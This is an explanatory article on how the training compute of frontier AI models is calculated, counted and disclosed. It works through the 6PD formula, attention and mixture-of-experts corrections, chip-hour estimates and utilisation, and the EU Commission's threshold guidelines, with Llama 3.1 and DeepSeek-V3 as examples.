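# Measuring and disclosing the compute used to train frontier AI models

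## What training compute is and why it is reported

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to produce an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total for the largest models exceeds 10^25. Developers use this number to plan and compare their models. Since 2023, governments have also used it in law as a simple way to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Companies and regulators do not all count the same operations. Most leading developers do not publish a total, so many of the available figures are outsiders' estimates.

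### How training works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers (the parameters) and a fixed scheme for calculating with them (the architecture). The parameters start with arbitrary values, so the output is initially noise. Training means repeatedly running data through the network and adjusting the parameters until the output improves.

Language models train mostly on text, which software first cuts into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of tokens through the network, mainly by multiplying large grids of numbers, and predicts the next token at each point in the text. It compares those predictions with the real text to calculate the loss, a number that falls as the predictions get better. In the backward pass, the computer works through the network in reverse to calculate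 how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. It then makes the changes and moves on to the next batch.

Training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, by the blogger leo1oel, gives the conventional figures of two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens therefore takes about four times the compute.

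Developers train frontier models in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, usually in one long and expensive run. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers then train it further in post-training, which includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task (rollouts), a scoring system or a person grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

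When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases of AI models. Epoch AI adds that this has been changing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can now use a lot of compute, and so can generating synthetic data, which is training text that another AI model writes.

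### An amount and a speed

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of such numbers, and the same abbreviation is used for a total of these operations. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, and measures how fast a chip works rather than how many operations it has performed. Technical papers often use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which makes the two easy to confuse.

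*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. One chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice, because real training runs almost never sustain a chip's rated speed. Developers therefore spread a large run over thousands or tens of thousands of chips.

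Reporting rules can use either total operations or operations per second. The US executive order of October 2023 set one reporting threshold for models, in total operations, and another for computing clusters, in operations per second. A company could cross the cluster threshold just by owning the machines, regardless of how it used them.

### Why the total came to matter

Interest in training compute rests on scaling laws, the regularities that appear when researchers train many models with different amounts of compute and plot the loss of each. The loss falls along a curve smooth enough to extrapolate. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, researchers fixed several compute budgets, trained models of various sizes within each, and looked for the size that gave the lowest loss. They found that as the budget rises, parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Compute captures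 both in one figure, whereas a regulator who looked only at parameters would miss a fairly small model trained on a vast amount of text.

Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks, which gave developers a reason to keep spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced ones, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all.

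Training compute is also a practical measure for regulators, partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. A company has to plan a run that will occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and it can calculate the expected number of operations from the intended architecture and amount of data. A rule can therefore apply while the model is still in training, for example by requiring protection against theft.

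Another reason to report training compute is that measuring it doesn't require testing the model. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and the well-known ones go out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark to escape a rule while leaving the model about as capable as before. Training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

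Training compute also correlates with cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the hardware for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they called rather optimistic. A limit at that level does not affect most university groups and small firms, at least until chips get cheaper.

Compute is only an indirect indicator of a model's risk. More compute tends to lower loss, lower loss tends to improve capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to increase risk, but none of these relationships is exact. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute each year. The harm a capable model can do also depends heavily on who uses it and how well society has prepared. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but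 call compute a very crude proxy for risk, and they want it used only as a first filter to identify models for closer examination.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which is one step further along that chain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who thought this much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress seems to come from getting more out of each operation. Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but objects that loss covers only pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between companies that split text into tokens differently or use different data. Operation counts avoid this second problem, provided everyone counts the same operations.

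Governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. The US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in general as often imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the value.

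### The Frontier Model Forum

Neither number means much without an agreed counting method. Some of the companies most affected set out to supply one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. The founding statement, in Google's post *Frontier Model Forum*, lists safety research, best practices and exchanging information with governments among the body's aims. It defines frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, but gives no compute figure.

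Not everyone saw the Forum mainly as a safety organisation. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members…*, a Fortune report from launch day, described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members, each of which must provide at least three years of financial support, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. It issues technical guidance and also sends comments to US government consultations. Its advice on counting training compute comes from people who know how training runs work and whose employers have a stake in the resulting figures.

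The Frontier Model Forum's advice is in a short issue brief, *Measuring Training Compute*, dated 2 May 2024. The Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities, but accepts compute as a useful stand-in until those mature. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later, on 20 May 2024. Its membership page lists six companies, including Amazon and Meta, but not xAI, which develops the Grok models, or any Chinese developer. The Forum's *Publications* list runs to July 2026 and includes no later brief on measuring compute.

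### Calculating, counting and telling

Arguments about training compute often run together three separate questions: how someone calculates the number, what they count, and whom they tell.

A developer can calculate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how fast and how long they ran. If both methods cover the same work, they should give roughly the same answer, so a large gap suggests an error or a poor assumption.

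Total training compute depends on which operations are counted, and better measurement cannot settle that question. For example, developers often save memory by having chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. According to leo1oel, this recomputation can add about a third to the work. A run that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP without the repeated operations could therefore reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with them. Both figures are correct, but they fall on opposite sides of 10^25. Whether to include compute used for synthetic data, abandoned experiments and post-training is also a matter of definition.

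A developer can publish its total training compute, give it to a regulator in confidence, or keep it private. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) includes expected compute, in FLOP, among the facts that companies could disclose before a frontier training run, either to the public or only to trusted parties such as their home governments. A government may therefore hold a careful figure that the public never sees. Companies also sometimes publish a total without explaining how they counted it, so readers cannot tell what it covers.

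### From 10^23 to 10^27

The table lists one model for each power of ten. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, which by about mid-2025 had found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Scale | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Llama 3, smallest version (Meta, April 2024) | 7.2 × 10^23 | Calculation from published model size and data |
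| 10^24 | DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek, May 2024) | 1.0 × 10^24 | Calculation from published model size and data |
| 10^25 | Inflection-2 (Inflection AI, November 2023) | 1.0 × 10^25 | Published by the developer |
| 10^26 | Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| 10^27 | Claude Mythos (Anthropic, April 2026) | 5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Outside guesses |

The rows are not in date order because developers still make small models alongside large ones. At the frontier, however, training compute grows fivefold a year, or tenfold about every 17 months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Grok 3, released less than two years later, took about twenty times as much.

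The figures lower in the table have weaker evidence behind them. Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 figure "high-precision", but based it on the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. In an overview of its findings, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

There are only guesses that any model has reached 10^27 FLOP. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt first put Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, then lowered his guess to 5 × 10^26. For the lower figure, he assumed that Anthropic had used a third of one large Amazon data centre for three months, at about 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. A commenter on the post defended the higher figure, calculating 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by assuming the same three months but nearly twice the computing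 power and 40 percent of peak speed.

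## Counting operations from a model's architecture

A developer can estimate a model's training compute with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the formula for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

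### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers, for example, has a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To calculate one output, the computer multiplies each input by the matching parameter and adds up the results. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and about one addition, so the layer takes about two million operations per token. Across all the layers, the forward pass takes about 2P operations per token, where P is the model's number of parameters.

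The backward pass requires two such calculations at every layer. One finds how the loss would change with each parameter, and the other finds how it would change with each input to the layer. The preceding layer's calculations use the second result. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4P operations per token. Together the two passes take about 6P operations per token, or 6PD over a training run of D tokens.

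Updating the parameters adds almost nothing to the operation count because it happens once per batch, not once per token. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on batches of up to 16 million tokens. At that size, the forward and backward passes take about 96 million operations per parameter for each batch, while the update takes only a handful.

Chips can do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and some papers count the pair as one operation. leo1oel calls this the most common reason published figures differ by a factor of two. Chip makers count the pair as two operations when they state a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills in its database, also counts two.

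### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published both of the numbers that the formula needs for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, so the simple formula applies:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The match with the calculated total shows that the published numbers are consistent with each other, but it is not an independent check because Meta probably used the same formula. The total covers only pretraining and is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

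### Repeated data

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats, so it can be much larger than the number of tokens in the dataset. Running the same text through the model twice takes twice as many operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) illustrate how much this matters with two examples of unnamed models. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is "general-purpose", and so subject to duties under the AI Act, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

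- **Model A** has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.
- **Model G** has 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or complete passes through the data. It therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission prints 1.5 × 10^23.

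Model G's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and Model A's does not, even though Model G is smaller and its dataset is less than a fiftieth the size of Model A's. Leaving out the number of epochs would put Model G at 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164.

Epochs also matter in fine-tuning, because developers often train on a small dataset several times. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuning, multiplied by the number of epochs. Reinforcement learning needs a different count because generating rollouts takes only forward passes.

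### Long contexts

A transformer processes text in stretches called contexts. Through a mechanism called attention, each token draws on information from the tokens before it. 6PD counts the operations in attention that use parameters, but not those that compare each token with the earlier ones and combine the results, because these involve no parameters. Longer contexts require more of these uncounted operations per token.

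Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the forward pass takes 2P + 2Lnd operations per token, where L is the number of layers, n is the context length in tokens, and d is the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the attention term, 2Lnd in the forward pass, is 6Lnd per token for training as a whole. This term adds a fraction Lnd/P to the simple estimate of 6P.

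Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Meta did most of the training with contexts of 8,192 tokens, where Lnd (layers × context length × width) is about 17 billion, or 4 percent of the parameter count P. It then lengthened the context in six stages to 131,072 tokens, using about 800 billion tokens of data. At the full length, attention adds 67 percent to the operation count based on parameters alone.

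Suppose the whole run processed 14.8 trillion tokens at the shorter length and 800 billion at the longest. Attention then adds 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the total from 3.79 × 10^25 to 4.07 × 10^25, so the simple formula is about 7 percent too low. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives almost the same total, 4.06 × 10^25.

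Even the longer calculation is approximate. The true addition is probably smaller, because only the last of the six stages used the full length and Meta blocked attention between unrelated documents that shared a context. But the total would be higher, nearer 4.3 × 10^25, if the 15.6 trillion tokens do not include the 800 billion, which Meta's description leaves somewhat unclear.

Researchers also disagree about the attention term, and some give a figure twice as large as Kaplan's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) suggests that they overlooked the fact that each token in a language model attends only to earlier tokens, which on average make up half the context.

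Smaller models are more sensitive to context length. The table uses Kaplan's term to show how much attention adds to 6PD for the three sizes of Llama 3.1. The last row is hypothetical, since Meta did not train these models on contexts that long.

| Context length (tokens) | 8B model (width 4,096) | 70B model (width 8,192) | 405B model (width 16,384) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| 131,072 | 215% | 123% | 67% |
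| 1,000,000 | 1,640% | 940% | 510% |

### The Commission's footnote 13

Kaplan and colleagues left attention out of their totals because their models were wide and their contexts short. In a transformer of the standard shape, P is about 12Ld². The ratio Lnd/P then simplifies to n/(12d), so attention is negligible when the model's width is much larger than one twelfth of the context length.

Footnote 13 of the Commission's guidelines contains nearly the same test, but it treats a model as large enough for 6PD if the number of parameters, rather than the width, is significantly larger than one twelfth of the context length. The guidelines cite Kaplan's paper as the source, so the substitution looks like a drafting slip. The AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that oversees these models, had used the same wording in its consultation draft that April.

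The two tests give different results for Llama 3.1 8B at a context length of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth of which is 10,923. The model easily passes the Commission's test because its 8 billion parameters are more than 700,000 times that number. It fails Kaplan's because its width is 4,096, less than half of 10,923. Kaplan's test is the right one here, because attention at that length takes more than twice as much compute as everything 6PD counts. A model with a billion parameters would fail the Commission's test only if its context exceeded 12 billion tokens.

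Including attention in the count could decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 405B on 3.5 trillion tokens, all in contexts of 131,072 tokens. The simple formula gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With attention included, the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

A careful developer would still catch the problem, because the Commission offers the formula only for "some" dense large language models and expects any estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent. For a model of this shape, attention alone exceeds 30 percent of the simple estimate once contexts average about 59,000 tokens. The error makes little difference to a run like Meta's, where only about 5 percent of the tokens came in long contexts, but it would matter more if developers did most of their training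 on very long documents.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so P should be the number of active parameters, not the total.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. For ten trillion training tokens, counting only the active parameters gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 4.0 × 10^25, about 18 times as much and well over the EU threshold.

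The Commission's final guidelines are less helpful than the AI Office's draft on how to count parameters in mixture-of-experts models. The draft defined P as the parameters active in each forward pass. The final guidelines define it as the total number of parameters but limit the formula to dense models. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model therefore has to use the guidelines' general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Applying that rule properly also means counting only the active parameters, as Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend.

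Activating fewer experts in a mixture-of-experts model reduces P but leaves the attention term unchanged. Attention then makes up a larger share of the total, so counts for long contexts need more care. The small network that chooses the experts also adds some operations, but the Frontier Model Forum would let developers ignore them as long as all their approximations together change the total by less than 5 percent.

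### Images and video

The formula assumes that the model uses each active parameter once per token. Convolutional networks, long the usual design for recognising images, do not meet that assumption because they apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels across 64 input channels, has 36,864 parameters. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer uses each parameter at about 50,000 positions, so the forward pass takes 3.7 billion operations. Counting two operations per parameter would give only 74,000. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the work without adding parameters. If the network processes a video frame by frame, the work also grows with the number of frames.

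For networks like these, Epoch AI adds up the operations in the forward pass layer by layer. It multiplies the sum by three to include the backward pass, then by the number of training examples and the number of epochs. Many newer image and video models are transformers that cut the picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. The simple formula can work for those if D counts patches, with the same correction for attention. The Commission's examples include one image model, whose compute it estimated from chip hours instead.

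### Embeddings

Some of a language model's parameters are not used in multiplication. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers by looking up a row in a table called the input embedding. The table's entries are parameters, but looking them up requires no arithmetic. The output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, is usually about the same size as the table, but its parameters are used in multiplication. An accurate P therefore excludes the input embedding and includes the output layer.

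In Llama 3.1 405B, the lookup table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, or half a percent of the total, so including it barely changes the compute estimate. In small models it can change the estimate a lot. Epoch AI's detailed count for the original 2017 transformer, which had 213 million parameters, is about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Using all 213 million parameters in 6PD gives 9.6 × 10^18. Leaving out the 62 million in the lookup tables gives 6.8 × 10^18, which is much closer to the detailed count.

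Kaplan and colleagues also left out the output layer. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, this omits 94 percent of the relevant parameters in a model with 5 million parameters, but only 8 percent in one with 900 million. Because the error shrinks as models grow, it distorts any trend fitted across model sizes. It was one of the main reasons Kaplan's group and the later Chinchilla study disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and data.

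Counting every operation still leaves some disagreement. The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), recalculated the training compute for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, as 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9 percent higher than the previous figure of 5.76 × 10^23.

### What the method needs and what a total reveals

To count the operations used to train a dense language model on short contexts, a developer needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed in each phase of training. For long contexts, the developer also needs the number of layers, the width and the mix of context lengths. A mixture-of-experts model requires the active parameter count, and a convolutional network requires the dimensions of each layer and the size of the images. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give regulators a formula for each phase, linked to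 documents that support the inputs. Developers would use the simple formula in most cases, and the detailed one when the simple formula gives a very different result from an estimate based on chip use.

A competitor who sees only the total learns the product of P and D. Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, but also with 200 billion parameters and about 32 trillion tokens. Anyone who knows either P or D can work out the other. A company that releases its model for download has already revealed the number of parameters, so publishing total pretraining compute also reveals roughly how much data it used.

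A competitor who knows only a model's training compute can still guess its parameter and token counts from a scaling law, by assuming that the developer chose the model size that gives the lowest loss for that compute. For 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Meta's scaling law predicts 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The guess is wrong when a developer trains a small model on unusually many tokens, often to make it cheaper to run. The smallest Llama 3 model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, would give 77 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens for that compute, but the model has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

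Developers may regard a model's architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. Partly for that reason, Erben and colleagues want regulators to rely mainly on chip use, which can be checked without either. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has the details, because an estimate from chip use usually requires guessing how much of the chips' rated speed the developer achieved.

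## Counting operations from chips and time

A developer can also estimate training compute from the machines that did the work, using the formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. The European Commission accepts either this method or a count of operations based on the model's architecture, and allows a 30 percent margin of error for both.

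Developers often publish N and L as a single figure, such as chip hours. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it trained an early image model, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 days of V100 time (the V100 is an older NVIDIA chip). Epoch AI turned this into an operation count by taking a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and assuming 30 percent utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

### Getting the inputs from logs

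Cluster software records how many chips a job occupied and for how long, and the chip maker's data sheet gives the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine, but NVIDIA shows how to calculate it in the instructions for a benchmark that trains a copy of Llama 3.1 405B for 50 steps. The training log gives the time per step. On 576 H100 chips, each step took 17.5 seconds and processed 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA puts the work at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per sequence, so the cluster ran at about 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is 542 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 55 percent of the H100's peak of 989 trillion.

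NVIDIA calculates the figure of 2.17 × 10^16 from the model's architecture by adding up the operations in each type of layer. If a developer measures utilisation this way and then multiplies it by N, L and H, the chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving operations per token times the number of tokens, which is the architecture count again. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence when the utilisation figure comes from the same run. It is stronger evidence when the utilisation figure comes from similar runs or from counters on the chips.

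Monitoring tools also display "GPU utilisation", which usually means the share of time a chip was doing any work. A chip can show nearly 100 percent on that measure while calculating at 40 percent of its peak speed, so this number does not belong in the formula.

### Runs that change size

The number of chips can change during a large run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips in one configuration and 16,384 in others. The Commission would have the developer apply the formula to each period and add the results. Suppose a run used 8,000 H100s for 30 days at 43 percent utilisation, then 16,000 for another 30 days at 41 percent. The first period comes to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second to 1.68 × 10^25, for a total of 2.56 × 10^25.

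For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. With 6,000 H100s and 4,000 A100s (peak 312 trillion FLOP/s), the average is 718 trillion FLOP/s. This works if both types achieve the same utilisation. If the H100s ran at 40 percent and the A100s at 50, weighting utilisation by the number of chips would overstate the total by about 5 percent, because it gives the slower chips too much weight. Calculating each type separately avoids this error.

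### The Commission's Models B and H

The Commission's guidelines work through two unnamed models with this method, both at an assumed utilisation of 50 percent.

- **Model B** generates images and trained for 200,000 hours on A100s. With the peak rounded to 300 trillion FLOP/s, the formula gives 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.
- **Model H** is a language model with a billion parameters that trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. The formula gives 370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission prints 6.5 × 10^23.

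Model B's total is so close to 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, that whether it exceeds the threshold depends on the assumed utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold. Model H would stay above the threshold at any utilisation over about 8 percent.

However, Model H's total is probably much too high. By the 6PD formula, a model with a billion parameters would have to process about 110 trillion tokens to use 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other language model in the Commission's list. Long contexts could explain part of the difference. Otherwise, either the chips ran well below 50 percent utilization or the hours included other work.

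### Assumed utilisation

Chips fall short of their peak speed mainly because they wait for data from memory or for other chips to finish a calculation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each step in DeepSeek's training setup took 19.9 seconds, including about 2 seconds when chips were idle because of gaps in the schedule.

Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilization range for large distributed runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent for language models. If the true figure is between 30 and 50 percent, an estimate that assumes 40 percent is off by at most 25 percent, which is within the Commission's margin. Over the wider range, the error can reach 50 percent. The Commission itself assumes 50 percent, which is at the top of Epoch AI's range and higher than the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA's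 benchmark reached 55 percent, but on a few hundred chips and for only 50 steps.

### Idle time and restarts

Utilisation calculated from step times applies only while training is running. A developer who multiplies it by calendar time, which includes stoppages, will overestimate the total number of operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned, but useful training filled more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. If the share were exactly 90 percent, utilisation of 41 percent during training would average 37 percent over the whole period, and using 41 percent for the whole period would overstate the total by 11 percent.

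After a crash, training resumes from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps that followed it. Chip hours include both attempts, whereas a token count based on the finished run includes only one. The effect is usually small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures lowered Llama 3's utilisation by about 1 percent.

Keeping complete records gets harder as clusters grow. Erben and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the cluster instead of asking for a log from every chip.

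### Peak speed and number formats

A chip has several peak speeds because it calculates faster with less precise numbers. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers speeds up training but does not reduce a model's training compute.

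When NVIDIA switched its 576-chip benchmark from 16-bit precision to FP8, the time per step fell from 17.5 to 11 seconds. The chips ran about 1.6 times as fast, but their theoretical peak doubled, so utilisation fell from 55 to 44 percent. Either utilisation figure gives the right total when used with the peak for the same precision. Using the FP8 peak with the 16-bit utilisation would double the total for the 16-bit run.

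NVIDIA also advertises speeds for sparse arithmetic, in which half the numbers in each small block are zero and the chip skips them. This doubles the quoted peak. The H100's sparse 16-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the same as its ordinary 8-bit peak, so the two are easy to confuse. Most large training runs do not use this kind of sparsity, so estimates of their compute should use the ordinary figure, which data sheets sometimes give only in a footnote.

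If a developer doesn't say which format it used, the error can be larger still. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Outsiders don't know the precision or whether the training used the chip's specialised matrix circuits, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Real training runs usually mix number formats. Erben and colleagues recommend looking only at the matrix multiplications, since the rest of the arithmetic is negligible. They suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format when several models share the same chips at different precisions, and accept that this may overestimate the total.

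### What counts as utilised

Utilisation has two common definitions. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) includes only the operations that the forward and backward passes need, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also includes recomputation. Recomputing every intermediate result adds a second forward pass, which raises the work from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. With full recomputation, a run with an MFU of 40 percent would have an HFU of 53 percent.

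The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out of the total, so model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which excludes it, fits the rule. Using hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), which includes it, could make the total a third too high. The choice made little difference for most of Llama 3.1's training, because Meta did not need recomputation at contexts of 8,192 tokens.

Even MFU can differ for the same run. Zhao and colleagues report both 43.7 and 38.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3's training setup at the same speed. The higher value counts attention as if every token were compared with every other token in its context, while the lower one counts only comparisons with earlier tokens. NVIDIA's benchmark uses the first method, so its 55 percent is slightly higher than the second method would give.

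### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to try both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 37 billion active parameters and pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture count is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on H800s, versions of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Zhao and colleagues' speed and utilisation figures imply the same 16-bit peak as the H100, about 989 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

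2,664,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first total by the second gives an implied utilisation of 35 percent, which is well within the normal range.

The remaining gap between 35 percent and DeepSeek's own figure of 38.9 percent arises because 6PD undercounts the operations. Six operations per active parameter gives 222 billion per token, while Zhao and colleagues put the number at about 250 billion for contexts of 4,096 tokens. Using 250 billion raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the implied utilisation to 39 percent.

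This is a good test of the arithmetic but not fully independent evidence. The published 2.664 million hours is exactly 14.8 times 180,000, the number of chip hours DeepSeek gives for each trillion tokens. DeepSeek may well have calculated the total from the training speed instead of adding up logged hours, in which case the total would leave out idle time. At the training speed Zhao and colleagues report, 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, the run would take almost the same number of chip hours.

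DeepSeek-V3 also shows how precision can mislead an outsider. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8 and kept attention and a few other sensitive parts in higher precision. The implied utilisation is only about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. Someone who knew the chip hours and the format, and assumed a typical utilisation of 40 percent, would have estimated 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the architecture count. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, but that depends on choosing a suitable utilisation for the format.

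DeepSeek also gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which includes post-training and extending the model's context. Combining this total with the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens would mix training stages, although the later stages add less than 5 percent to the pretraining hours.

### Checking Llama 3.1

Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives chip hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. The table compares them with DeepSeek-V3, using 15.6 trillion tokens for the 405B model and 15 trillion for the two smaller models.

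| Model | Chip hours | FLOP at full 16-bit peak | FLOP from 6PD | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.664 million | 9.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 1.10 × 10^26 | 3.79 × 10^25 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 5.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% |

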